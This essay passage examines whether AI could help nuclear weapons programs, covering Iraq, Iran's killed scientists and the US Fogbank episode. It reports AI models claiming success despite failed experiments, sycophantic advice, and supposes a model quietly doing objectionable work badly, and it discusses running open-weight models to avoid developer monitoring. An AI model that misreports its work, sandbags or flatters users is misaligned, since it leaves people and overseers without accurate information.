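In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans borrows a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, strong institutions discourage politicians from meddling in technical decisions. Politicians can still interfere, but they face consequences and break accepted norms when they do. In a neopatrimonial state, which runs on personal loyalty to the ruler, he can interfere easily, and officials practically expect it.

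The damage starts when a ruler who badly wants a bomb takes charge of technical matters. He sets deadlines, changes plans and promotes people he trusts. As the scientists lose control of their work, they also lose much of their professional commitment. They blame each other for delays and stop reporting them honestly, because they could be punished for it. The ruler then makes decisions with worse information, and when the program falls further behind, he interferes more.

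Hymans expects the most invasive management where the ruler wants the bomb most. He claims that neopatrimonial states usually take much longer to build one and fail more often, not that they can't succeed. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, describes a similar spiral in a formal model of dictatorship. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but raises what he would lose if he fell, so he values loyalty over competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

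Whether AI monitoring would help depends partly on which explanation of Iraq's nuclear program is right. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam's main problem was that nobody could check his scientists' claims. If so, better checks might have helped. But if the scientists mainly needed their superiors to leave them alone, as Hymans argues, a tool that let Saddam inspect their work every day could have done more harm than his ignorance of it did.

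### What a ruler could learn from a model

A model could check progress reports against other records. A team that claims to have finished a batch of parts should have used a matching amount of material, electricity and machine time. In a program with thousands of staff, few people have time to compare all these records, but a model could do it every night.

AI could also draw up realistic schedules. A model can estimate a range of finish dates from how long similar jobs have taken, whereas a frightened manager starts with the date the ruler wants. But evidence from real projects is thin. In *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026), a very small study, managers said AI had made progress harder to monitor because part of the work now took place in their staff's individual exchanges with models. They also had to allow time for reviewing the models' output.

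A second opinion from AI could make a ruler less dependent on a few favored scientists. After the Second World War, Argentina's president Juan Perón chose the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter to lead his nuclear program. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he realized his mistake only when the rest of the world ridiculed the claim. Hymans calls Richter part con man and part madman, and says rulers like Perón struggle to tell real experts from frauds and spies. Perón could have used a model limited to published physics to find out which measurements to demand before he announced anything.

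But a ruler could use the same model to overrule good scientists. Saddam's ignorance of nuclear science limited how far he could meddle in technical details. With a model to brief him, he could have disputed any choice his scientists made.

### Ten teams that exaggerate by a fifth

A planning model's forecasts are only as accurate as the figures it receives. Suppose a project has ten teams, each with 100 equal tasks to finish. After 24 months, every team has finished 50 tasks but reports 60 to stay out of trouble. The model adds up the reports and projects that work will continue at the reported pace.

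| After 24 months | Based on the teams' reports | Based on a true count |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 1,000 | 600 | 500 |
| Tasks finished per month | 25 | About 21 |
| Months of work left | 16 | 24 |
| Project finishes in | Month 40 | Month 48 |

The model's forecast is eight months too early, and the reports contain no sign of the error. Honest mistakes would largely cancel out across ten teams, but exaggerations that come from fear all go in the same direction, so adding more teams does not help. If nobody checks, every team will report its last task complete in month 40, when it has finished only about 83 tasks. The ruler may discover this only when he orders the teams to combine their work.

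Honest reporting is also dangerous for a team when the others exaggerate. If one team reports 50 tasks while the other nine report 60, the model forecasts that the honest team will finish in month 48 and the others in month 40. The honest team appears to be delaying the whole project by eight months, so a ruler who trusts the forecast will punish the only team that told him the truth.

Independent measurements would correct the forecast. Suppose inspectors visit two randomly chosen teams without warning and count 50 finished tasks at each. The model can then reduce all the reported figures by a sixth, which gives the right total of 500 and a finish in month 48. Two teams are a small sample, so this works only if the other teams exaggerate by about as much. It also stops working once the teams find out about the correction, because they can report 72, which the model will reduce to 60.

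The ruler therefore has to keep measuring, using people who don't depend on the teams or on pleasing him. A state that can protect honest inspectors has already solved part of its management problem. Sensors and cameras could do some of the measuring, but staff would have to install and maintain them.

### False reports that look complete

AI also makes a false report easier to write. A team leader could ask a model for a detailed account of 60 finished tasks, including a few believable setbacks. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, shows that a report can look thorough while missing most of the important facts, even when nobody intends to deceive. Kumar compared 121 reports by humanitarian organizations on five disasters with 261 reports that AI models wrote from social media posts. On one disaster, one of the four AI judges rated the best set of AI reports as covering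 about as many of the expected topics as the human ones. But across the three main disasters, the AI reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures that officials published the same day, largely because the posts lacked them.

AI systems can misreport their own work too. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous AI research in which the models consistently reported success despite clear failures. They did so partly because they judged the results from summary files written during the experiments rather than the raw logs. A planning model that read only managers' summaries would have the same weakness.

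Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested progress reports more systematically. They asked AI agents handling simulated customer-service cases which stage they had reached and compared the answers with the task's true state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in at least 87 percent of checks before they acted and after they finished, but in less than 12 percent of checks in between. Most of their wrong answers named an earlier stage, so unlike frightened officials, they tended to understate their progress. The newer GPT-6 Astra always named the correct stage mid-task once the researchers disregarded its formatting errors, but it did so only 48 percent of the time after finishing.

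Managers who use AI agents would thus need to check for errors by both the agents and the people who supervise them. The agents' errors are probably easier to fix, because an agent has no family to protect and developers can retrain it.

### Watching the staff

A ruler who distrusts progress reports may try to watch the people who write them. A model could read every message in a program and look for signs of sabotage or disloyalty. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) explain in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* why such a search produces many false accusations when real offenders are rare. In a program with 20,000 staff, ten of whom are deliberately slowing the work, a system that classifies people correctly 99 percent of the time would probably catch nearly all ten but also flag about 200 innocent people. Under someone like Kamel, many skilled workers could lose their jobs or freedom. Other staff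 would learn to avoid whatever behavior triggered the alarm, which might include asking for help or admitting a mistake.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue more broadly in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can reinforce autocrats' mistakes. Democracies learn whether their policies work from elections, the press and open criticism, but autocrats suppress these sources. Machine learning seems to offer them the same information without the political risk, but the ruler's ideology influences what the system measures and which results count as success, so the output tends to confirm what he already believes. His subordinates are afraid to correct him, and he becomes more confident in his mistakes.

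One example shows that officials can suppress bad news before it reaches any AI. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease outbreaks. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, local authorities did not use it. They punished the doctor who first reported the disease and, until important political meetings had ended, repeatedly said there were no new cases. A model analyzing data from the national system would have received the same false information as the leaders in Beijing.

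The essay offers little direct evidence about AI. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later described its bolder arguments as "plausibility claims." He pointed to stronger evidence from Eddie Yang, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took a Chinese social media company's political-sensitivity model and tested it on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The model performed poorly because people had learned to censor themselves. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved its accuracy significantly. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma." According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), more repression leaves less information to train AI on.

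The historian Yuval Harari had argued in 2018 that AI could instead turn the concentration of information, once a weakness of authoritarian states, into an advantage. A reader of Farrell's post objected that China's government has stayed in power since 1949 using informants and reports from local officials, so it may not need especially accurate data about public opinion. Anastasopoulos and Lian are also skeptical of AI's power to predict dissent, but concede it can help autocrats with narrower tasks, such as identifying known individuals and sorting leads for human investigators.

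The argument is also weaker for a nuclear program than for public opinion, because an inspector can count finished parts, while nobody can directly count how many citizens are secretly angry. And a general-purpose model already contains a great deal of uncensored outside knowledge, much like what the Twitter posts provided for Yang's model. A ruler can use it to learn that a promised schedule is far shorter than similar industrial projects have needed, even if everyone around him says otherwise. But the model depends on local records to determine whether a particular machine worked last Tuesday, and "Spirals of Delusion" gives good reasons to distrust those records.

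### Advice that flatters the ruler

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) argues that managers need an adviser that questions their proposals, whereas a sycophantic model accepts any proposal. A ruler already surrounded by flatterers would gain little from such a model.

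Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, measured how this can mislead people. They gave 557 participants the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Participants told a chatbot their guess, and it showed them another sequence. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without special instructions, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when the chatbot used random sequences of even numbers.

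The chatbot could mislead them using only true statements. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 becomes more confident, although the example would have fit the true rule just as well. Batista and Griffiths show why people learn nothing on average from this kind of evidence. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the original sequence, and d₁ a new example chosen to fit the person's guess. If people pick guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is, then E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀), meaning that the new example leaves the average belief unchanged. Each person still becomes surer of their own guess. Similarly, a ruler who asks a model for signs that his scientists are stalling may receive true facts that fit an ordinary technical delay as well as they fit his suspicion.

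*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar effect in personal quarrels. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received sycophantic AI responses about a conflict felt more in the right than those who received non-sycophantic ones, even in scenarios where most outside judges thought the participant was wrong. These quarrels resemble a ruler's dispute with his scientists more closely than a number puzzle does, but the experiments compared two kinds of AI and do not show what people would have thought without any AI.

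The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and charitable choices. They stated which way they were leaning, and then some talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the choices of opposing groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent predicted that AI would push people further apart. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic had a smaller benefit, but did not push people significantly further apart than having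 no AI.

These results are compatible if the value of AI advice depends on whether the model has information the user lacks. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI could mention considerations that people had overlooked, and this outweighed the flattery. In the number puzzle, people learned only from examples the chatbot picked to suit their guesses. A ruler would therefore probably get useful advice on general questions, such as how long it takes to train technicians or whether two technical methods can share equipment. He would get worse advice about who is to blame for a delay, because the model would have little information beyond what he and his staff had given it.

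Rulers may also choose how much flattery they get. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so most people may not want more flattery than current models give. But they may dislike getting less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective AI 3.66 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47. Officials who set up a model for a dictator would have a stronger motive than any commercial developer to avoid offending the user.

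Flattery could also affect advice to subordinates. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models defer more to an opinion when it is attributed to someone of recognized rank, such as a board-certified physician. An earlier study found that claimed expertise made little difference, but it used general descriptions of skill instead of official positions. If rank does matter, an engineer who mentions the minister's deadline when asking for a schedule may get one that fits the deadline too closely. The engineer could avoid this simply by not mentioning the minister.

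### A business adviser in Kenya

Good advice helps only people who can recognize and use it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half received a GPT-4-based AI adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp with three to five practical suggestions, and the rest received a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed revenue and profits three times before the trial began and four times afterward.

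On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses were below the median at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those above the median did about 15 percent better. The loss is more certain than the gain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain just includes zero.

Weaker and stronger business owners asked AI similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it, according to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a journal article by Otis and colleagues. The article rejects their earlier explanation that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, weaker owners were more likely to adopt generic suggestions such as cutting prices, while stronger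 ones chose changes that suited their business.

A shop is much simpler than a weapons program, and models have improved greatly since the 2023 trial. A better model would offer fewer bad suggestions, which should reduce the harm to weak managers. But a manager like Kamel could still pick the one suggestion that matched his instincts, such as making teams compete, and ignore advice to let them share results. A better plan also doesn't guarantee better management. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who practiced with an AI system scored 7.1 percentage points higher on their business plans than 16 who did not, but none of them had to run a business on those plans.

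### Shelter inside a coercive state

Coercive states do not always ruin their technical projects. Stalin's physicists had more to fear than most scientists, yet they kept enough autonomy to build a bomb. Hymans explains this by treating the Soviet Union as a bureaucratic state, closer to the western European model than to one-man rule, and therefore good at "big science" despite its other failings. He takes that view from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, so he did not invent it to rescue his theory. Still, with only 17 programs to compare, it is hard to test whether Soviet institutions protected the physicists or Stalin chose to spare them.

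In China, the protection depended more clearly on one person. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, valued expertise above political loyalty and told people, "As a manager, I am a servant." China tested its first bomb in 1964, nine years after the project began and three years ahead of its original target. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on pig farms and badly disrupted China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans argues that under a merely competent manager, China would not have had a bomb before the Cultural Revolution, and probably not ten years later either.

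AI could make this kind of protection easier to provide. If a small team with good models can do the work of a large one, a patron has fewer people to protect and fewer rivals to satisfy. A model can also help the patron turn technical results into reports that a ruler understands, and reliable measurements might reassure the ruler and lead him to interfere less. Faster work would also help, because the protection may not last. If AI had saved Nie's scientists a year, they would have finished three years before the Cultural Revolution instead of two.

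But AI could also remove some of the reasons rulers leave scientists alone. A ruler who cannot understand technical work has to trust someone who does, and he has a reason not to jail physicists he cannot replace. With a capable model, he may feel less need to trust his scientists or keep them out of jail. He might be wrong about what the model can replace, and he might not find out until the scientists are gone.

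## Iran after the killing of its scientists: could a model replace missing experts?

Foreign attacks have killed many of Iran's senior nuclear scientists. Between 2010 and 2026, bombs, gunfire and air strikes killed more than twenty people whom Israel or outside analysts linked to the country's nuclear work. This makes Iran the best present-day case for asking whether an AI model could replace experts a program has lost.

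### The losses

Four scientists died in attacks in Tehran between January 2010 and January 2012. Bombs killed three, and gunmen on a motorcycle shot the other. A fifth scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, survived a car bomb. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence considered the architect of Iran's weapons program. Iran blamed Israel, which at the time neither confirmed nor denied a role.

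Published counts of these early killings differ. Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* gives five deaths for 2010 to 2012, possibly because some lists combine the dead and the wounded. The older *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, for example, counts five people "killed or injured". *Targeting Nuclear Scientists Used to Be Covert Ops*, by the political scientists Jordan and Whitlark, counts ten deaths from 2007 until June 2025 but does not name them.

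The attacks of June 2025 were on a different scale, and Israel claimed them openly. The IDF (2025), Israel's military, announced that its opening strikes had killed nine senior scientists and experts. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), an Associated Press story, gave a higher total near the end of the 12-day war. The highest count, 19, comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. But the institute, a Washington think tank, found no evidence that eight of the 19 had worked for the weapons program. One of the 19 was the wife of another victim, and another, an AI specialist, may have died only because a neighboring building exploded.

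The other eleven appear on a list that the Israeli military published. Their average age was 60. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's organized weapons project, which ended in 2003 or 2004. All eleven had ties to SPND, a defense research organization that later employed many Amad veterans, and six were senior managers there.

The institute believes weapons work continued after 2003. Iran says its program has always been peaceful, and in 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that it was not actively pursuing a bomb. If the agencies were right, the dead scientists mattered mainly because Iran could have drawn on their experience if its leaders decided to build one.

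A second war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IDF said it had also killed the chairman of SPND and one of his predecessors. DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reports that in March Israel's prime minister announced the death of a senior nuclear scientist and later of two more. Washington and Tehran agreed in June to halt the war. Iran had quickly replaced the leaders it lost, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), but a general may be easier to replace than a weapons physicist, since armies train deputies to take over.

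### What remains of the program

Inspections were a key part of the interim deal (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*, 2026). But in November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Inspectors have visited only one Iranian facility since June 2025, the Bushehr power plant. At a board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

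The most important unknown is what remains of Iran's enriched uranium. On June 13, 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency cannot establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Much of it is probably under the rubble of bombed sites.

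According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 war, or whether the plant holds nuclear material. Hiding the plant does not necessarily mean that it works. Hymans observed in 2012 that when Iran concealed weapons-related work, it was often because the work was at an early stage or going badly.

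The value of a stand-in expert depends on this uranium. If Iran cannot recover it or enrich more, lack of fissile material would be the main obstacle, and neither a physicist nor a model would bring a bomb much closer. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based nuclear analyst, told the Associated Press in 2025 that material was the key element and that the rest was "reasonably well-known." If Iran can reach the stockpile, its position would be more like Iraq's in 1990, when Kamel's crash program had reactor fuel but lacked time, skill and good management.

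### Does the knowledge survive?

Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that the scientists killed in June 2025 "basically had everything in their mind" and that their deaths had set the program back many years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, replied that the blueprints would survive and that less qualified substitutes would eventually complete the work. Fitzpatrick concedes a delay, so the two men disagree mostly about its length. Official forecasts of when Iran would get the bomb have a poor record. Hymans notes that most American and Israeli estimates of the 1990s said by 2000, and that officials then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015.

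Abbasi-Davani argued in April 2025, two months before an Israeli strike killed him, that Iran had spread its nuclear knowledge across universities and research centers nationwide. Jordan and Whitlark also point out that thousands of other scientists may work in the program. But presumably most know about reactors, enrichment or general physics, and far fewer have worked on a weapon. The institute thinks the most sensitive knowledge, including how the parts of the project fitted together, was probably limited to a few people for fear of leaks. Its president, David Albright, told Reuters that knowledge can't be bombed, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed" (Miami Herald, 2026).

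Both sides can be right about different kinds of knowledge. Iran can probably still train physicists, but it has fewer people who remember what the Amad Plan tried. Someone who joined at 25 in the project's last year would have been about 47 in 2025, and most of the scientists killed were older. Many of them would soon have retired anyway, though that would have left more time to pass on what they knew.

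Padovan finds that the killings fall short of what MacKenzie and Spinardi call "uninvention", because some of the experts are still alive and Iranian universities continue to train others. Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas in Tehran and on the northern coast. Padovan judges that the damage is real but measured in years.

Hymans warned in 2012 that assassinations and air raids were "a loser's bet." He argued that they unite scientists behind rulers they would otherwise resent, and that nationalism can partly make up for poor organization, which he considered Iran's greatest obstacle. He cited management researchers Pari Namazie and Monir Tayeb, who found that the regime had historically preferred loyal employees to qualified ones. If he is right, the attacks may have deprived Iran of expertise while easing its management problem.

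Some evidence supports his view. Iranian state media marked National Elites Day in October 2026 by honoring the dead scientists as martyrs (PressTV, *National Elites Day*, 2026). This shows how the government wants scientists to feel, but they may not feel that way. Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the program. Scientists who suspect that a colleague is an informant are unlikely to cooperate well, however patriotic they are. Without public figures on recruitment or resignations, outsiders cannot tell whether anger or fear has had the greater effect.

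Earlier cases are a limited guide to Iran's. Jordan and Whitlark collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop a weapons program. They conclude that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to destroy it, and could make a government want the bomb more. But most earlier attacks were covert and aimed at one person, and few resemble the killing of a whole group of colleagues while bombers destroyed their laboratories.

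### What an expert takes to the grave

Abbasi-Davani's career shows how many jobs one senior scientist can do. He held several doctorates, wrote more than 40 papers and supervised many theses. In the 1990s he helped more than 200 experts draw up a national nuclear plan. He also sat on the committee that oversaw the weapons project. In 2000 the committee's members thought he had taken on too much and needed to delegate. Later he ran Iran's atomic energy organization and served in parliament.

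A model could most easily replace a killed scientist's textbook knowledge. Leading models cover more published physics and engineering than any one person does, but Iranian universities teach the same material, so a model would add little. The main benefit would be that a specialist could get quick answers about a neighboring field without having to bring another colleague into the secret.

A senior scientist's memory of past experiments would be much harder to replace. He remembers which tests failed, which explanations turned out to be wrong and which ideas the team dropped for lack of money. Models are not trained on the secret records, apart from the excerpts that outside analysts have published, and reasoning cannot recover a measurement that nobody wrote down.

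Iran wrote a great deal down. When its leaders scaled back the Amad Plan in 2003, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist who died in the 2025 strikes, urged his colleagues to document everything they had done. In 2018 Israeli agents took about 110,000 documents from a Tehran warehouse, and in 2025 Israel apparently destroyed another copy of the archive. If Iran has further copies, a model could help newcomers search them, although the American laboratories have found that such records can leave out a lot. Recording more for use with a model would also create a new archive that a foreign service could steal.

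Judgment depends on that memory, because an experienced scientist compares each new result with earlier ones. Models can reason well about a problem described to them, but Reilly and colleagues found that even the best models rarely chose the right next experiment in ordinary laboratory work, where far more has been published than in weapons work. A model might shorten the five to ten years it takes to train a weapons designer by criticizing proposals and catching calculation errors, but trainees would still need results of their own to learn from.

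A model could not supply an expert's authority. Six of the eleven men on the Israeli list were senior managers, and the institute counts their management experience among the hardest things to replace. Such people can settle a dispute between teams or persuade a minister to wait. A deputy promoted into the job does not gain his predecessor's reputation, and a well-argued memo written with a model's help won't make up for that if the minister does not trust him.

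The scientists trained their successors partly through classroom teaching, which a model can do. Ten of the eleven held university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, whose president admitted that the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill. But the professors also spotted talented students and brought some of them into secret work. Tehranchi was president of Islamic Azad University, and the institute describes an agreement under which one of the university's branches helped a front for SPND recruit postgraduates. Choosing recruits is harder now that any of them might be an informant.

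Iran has also relied on teachers abroad. Carrigan reports that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, and at least three of the eleven had Russian doctorates. A model could replace many of the lectures in such training, but not the months of work in a foreign laboratory.

In practice, Iran would promote one of the less qualified substitutes Fitzpatrick describes and give that person a model, rather than rely on a model alone. This is more promising because a deputy knows part of the secret history and can recognize some bad advice. It works best when a team has lost one member and the others can fill in the background. Several of the dead scientists on the institute's list shared specialties, so the attacks killed some of the colleagues who could have covered for one another. A newcomer who inherits a whole group's work may not know what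 to ask the model.

### Access to models

The leading models of late 2026 are available only through their developers, who build in safeguards and monitor for misuse. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Developers can also remove dangerous information from a model's training data, but *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the effectiveness of this filtering an open research question. The forum adds that developers struggle to decide what to block because so much of the relevant information is secret. Its workshops covered theft and sabotage at civilian sites, not states that have their own scientists and uranium.

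Nuclear weapons have also received less attention than other dangers. In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that several leading developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. They argue that companies have often held back from restrictions that would affect commercially valuable models.

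Surveillance may deter a secret program from using AI more than refusals do. Every question sent to a developer's model leaves a record on a foreign company's computers, and a series of questions can reveal what the program is working on and where it is stuck. Iran would hardly want to reveal this kind of information, for which Washington offers $20 million.

Open-weight models avoid this exposure because they run on the user's own computers. The best ones are Chinese and lag the leading models by some months, which matters little to a project that takes years. If the lag is less than a year, they are already at least as capable as the models that beginners used in the Active Site trial in mid-2025. Iran could keep copies in several places, so one air strike would not eliminate the model as it could an expert.

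Iran's program would still have to supply the hardware and people to run a model, and decide which staff may use it. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military effects depend more on organizations than on the capabilities of any one model. A program that has dispersed its scientists and suspects them of spying would find it hard to share a tool that works best with access to everyone's results.

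A model that accepts a task may still do it badly without saying so, perhaps because it objects to the work. Its users may think it tried and failed, especially in a program that has lost the people best able to judge the result.

### Wrong answers that nobody can check

A more common problem is guessing. Models that lack an answer sometimes give a wrong one instead of saying so, and some do this far more often than others.

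The same tendency to guess does far more harm in a secret field than in a public one. Suppose one model guesses on 60 percent of the questions it cannot answer correctly, and another on 5 percent. A weapons program asks each model 100 questions about a well-documented subject, and each can answer 80 correctly. It then asks each model 100 questions about the dead scientists' own work, and each can answer only 20 correctly.

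| How often the model guesses when it does not know | Public subject | Secret subject |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 92 answers, 12 of them wrong | 68 answers, 48 of them wrong |
| 5 percent | 81 answers, 1 of them wrong | 24 answers, 4 of them wrong |

The model that guesses more gets about one answer in eight wrong on the public subject and about seven in ten wrong on the secret one. The example assumes that a model guesses equally often in both fields, which may not be true.

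Users can check a doubtful answer on a public subject by looking it up or asking another specialist. This is harder when the subject is secret, because the model may be replacing the expert who would have noticed a mistake. The program could compare answers from several models, but models trained on similar public texts may share the same gaps and produce the same plausible but wrong answer. Otherwise, the program would have to run an experiment, which takes time and material and may attract foreign intelligence agencies' attention.

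A model that seldom guesses would be safer, but in this example it would leave 76 of the 100 secret questions unanswered. Those gaps would at least help Iran list what it had lost. Its scientists would then have to repeat the missing experiments, as Soviet and British scientists did in the 1940s, but with fewer experienced colleagues and under the threat of another air strike.

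## Fogbank and today's American laboratories: AI in a mature nuclear complex

The United States has lost nuclear weapons expertise too, through retirement rather than assassination. But it still has working laboratories and factories, decades of test results and thousands of specialists, so AI assistance should have its best chance there. Most of the difficulties of using AI in the American complex would be worse in a program starting from nothing.

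### The material nobody could make

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began refurbishing the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The work required a new supply of Fogbank, a secret material last made in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood production had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities.

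NNSA ranked Fogbank among the project's highest risks from the start and made a sensible plan. The agency would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, run tests in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case the work failed.

NNSA did not carry out any of these steps properly. The new plant, at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, opened about a year late. It was the site's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, its schedule allowed no time for delays, and NNSA and the contractor disagreed over how to apply the safety rules. The W76 program manager warned senior officials but had no authority over construction. NNSA stopped funding the pilot plant's work after 2003 to pay for other warheads, and later resumed only part of the funding. It dropped the substitute because the Navy preferred a material already proven in nuclear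 tests, and because NNSA was confident that it could repeat what it had done before. Yet NNSA's own review of another warhead project had concluded that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost NNSA $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

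Los Alamos explained the technical cause in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original workers had unknowingly relied on a feature of the old process that affected a later step, and nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. The new plant used an improved version of an early step, which changed this feature and made the final material worse. Once engineers understood the connection, they could control the feature. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

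Some advocates of new warhead designs cited the episode as evidence that the country could not keep remaking old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* uses the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite, that existing programs are enough to maintain the arsenal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that NNSA's poor planning and management did at least as much harm as the loss of trained people. Both groups have a political interest in that reading, but GAO's dates support the point about management. The new plant and the warhead were each one year late. With the full two years of practice, engineers might have found the hidden feature before it caused a delay.

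### Could a model have found the cause sooner?

A model with access to every surviving document could have helped with the diagnosis. Some of the new team's failures resembled ones the original scientists had noted, and a model given both sets of notes might have matched them within hours. It could also have listed every difference between the old process and the new one. That list would have included the change that caused the trouble, though perhaps near the bottom, because the change was meant as an improvement and few people would have suspected it.

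The documents could not have confirmed the cause, because nobody had recorded how the feature affected the later step. Engineers would have known from the model where to look first, but they would still have had to measure the material and make new batches with and without the suspected cause.

NNSA took about a year to get from discovering bad batches to successful production, so a faster diagnosis in 2007 could have saved a year at most. It would also have avoided much of the $47 million that NNSA spent on the substitute and on standby. A model might have saved more if NNSA had used it from 2000 alongside a properly funded pilot plant that ran the new process long enough to reveal the fault. In that case, the experiments would have contributed at least as much as the model.

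AI planning would have added less. NNSA had already identified the risk and written a good plan, and the program manager raised the alarm as soon as the new plant missed its opening date. Unlike Obeidi in Iraq, the manager did not have to fear prison for reporting a delay, but the warning still had no effect. A model could have repeated the warning, but it could not have given the manager control of the construction site.

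GAO's audit also describes a failure that a model could have helped prevent. While NNSA refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, the Air Force officer overseeing the work lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. The Air Force did not object to missing tests until NNSA was about to start full production. With a model, the officer could have compared the agreed tests with the completed ones and asked what each omission meant. A model suits this task because the officer needed to understand the work rather than do it, and specialists nearby could confirm the model's answers.

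Even a well-funded program's cost data can mislead a model. NNSA's cost estimate for refurbishing the W76 rose from $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2005, then fell to $2.7 billion in 2006. Both the number of warheads in the plan and the rules about which overhead costs to include had changed. A planning model trained on these figures without that explanation would have misestimated the cost of refurbishment.

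MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that "uninvention" would take two generations, but the United States lost much of its skill in making one material, Fogbank, during a gap of roughly a decade, even though the rest of its nuclear complex kept working.

### Searching eighty years of records

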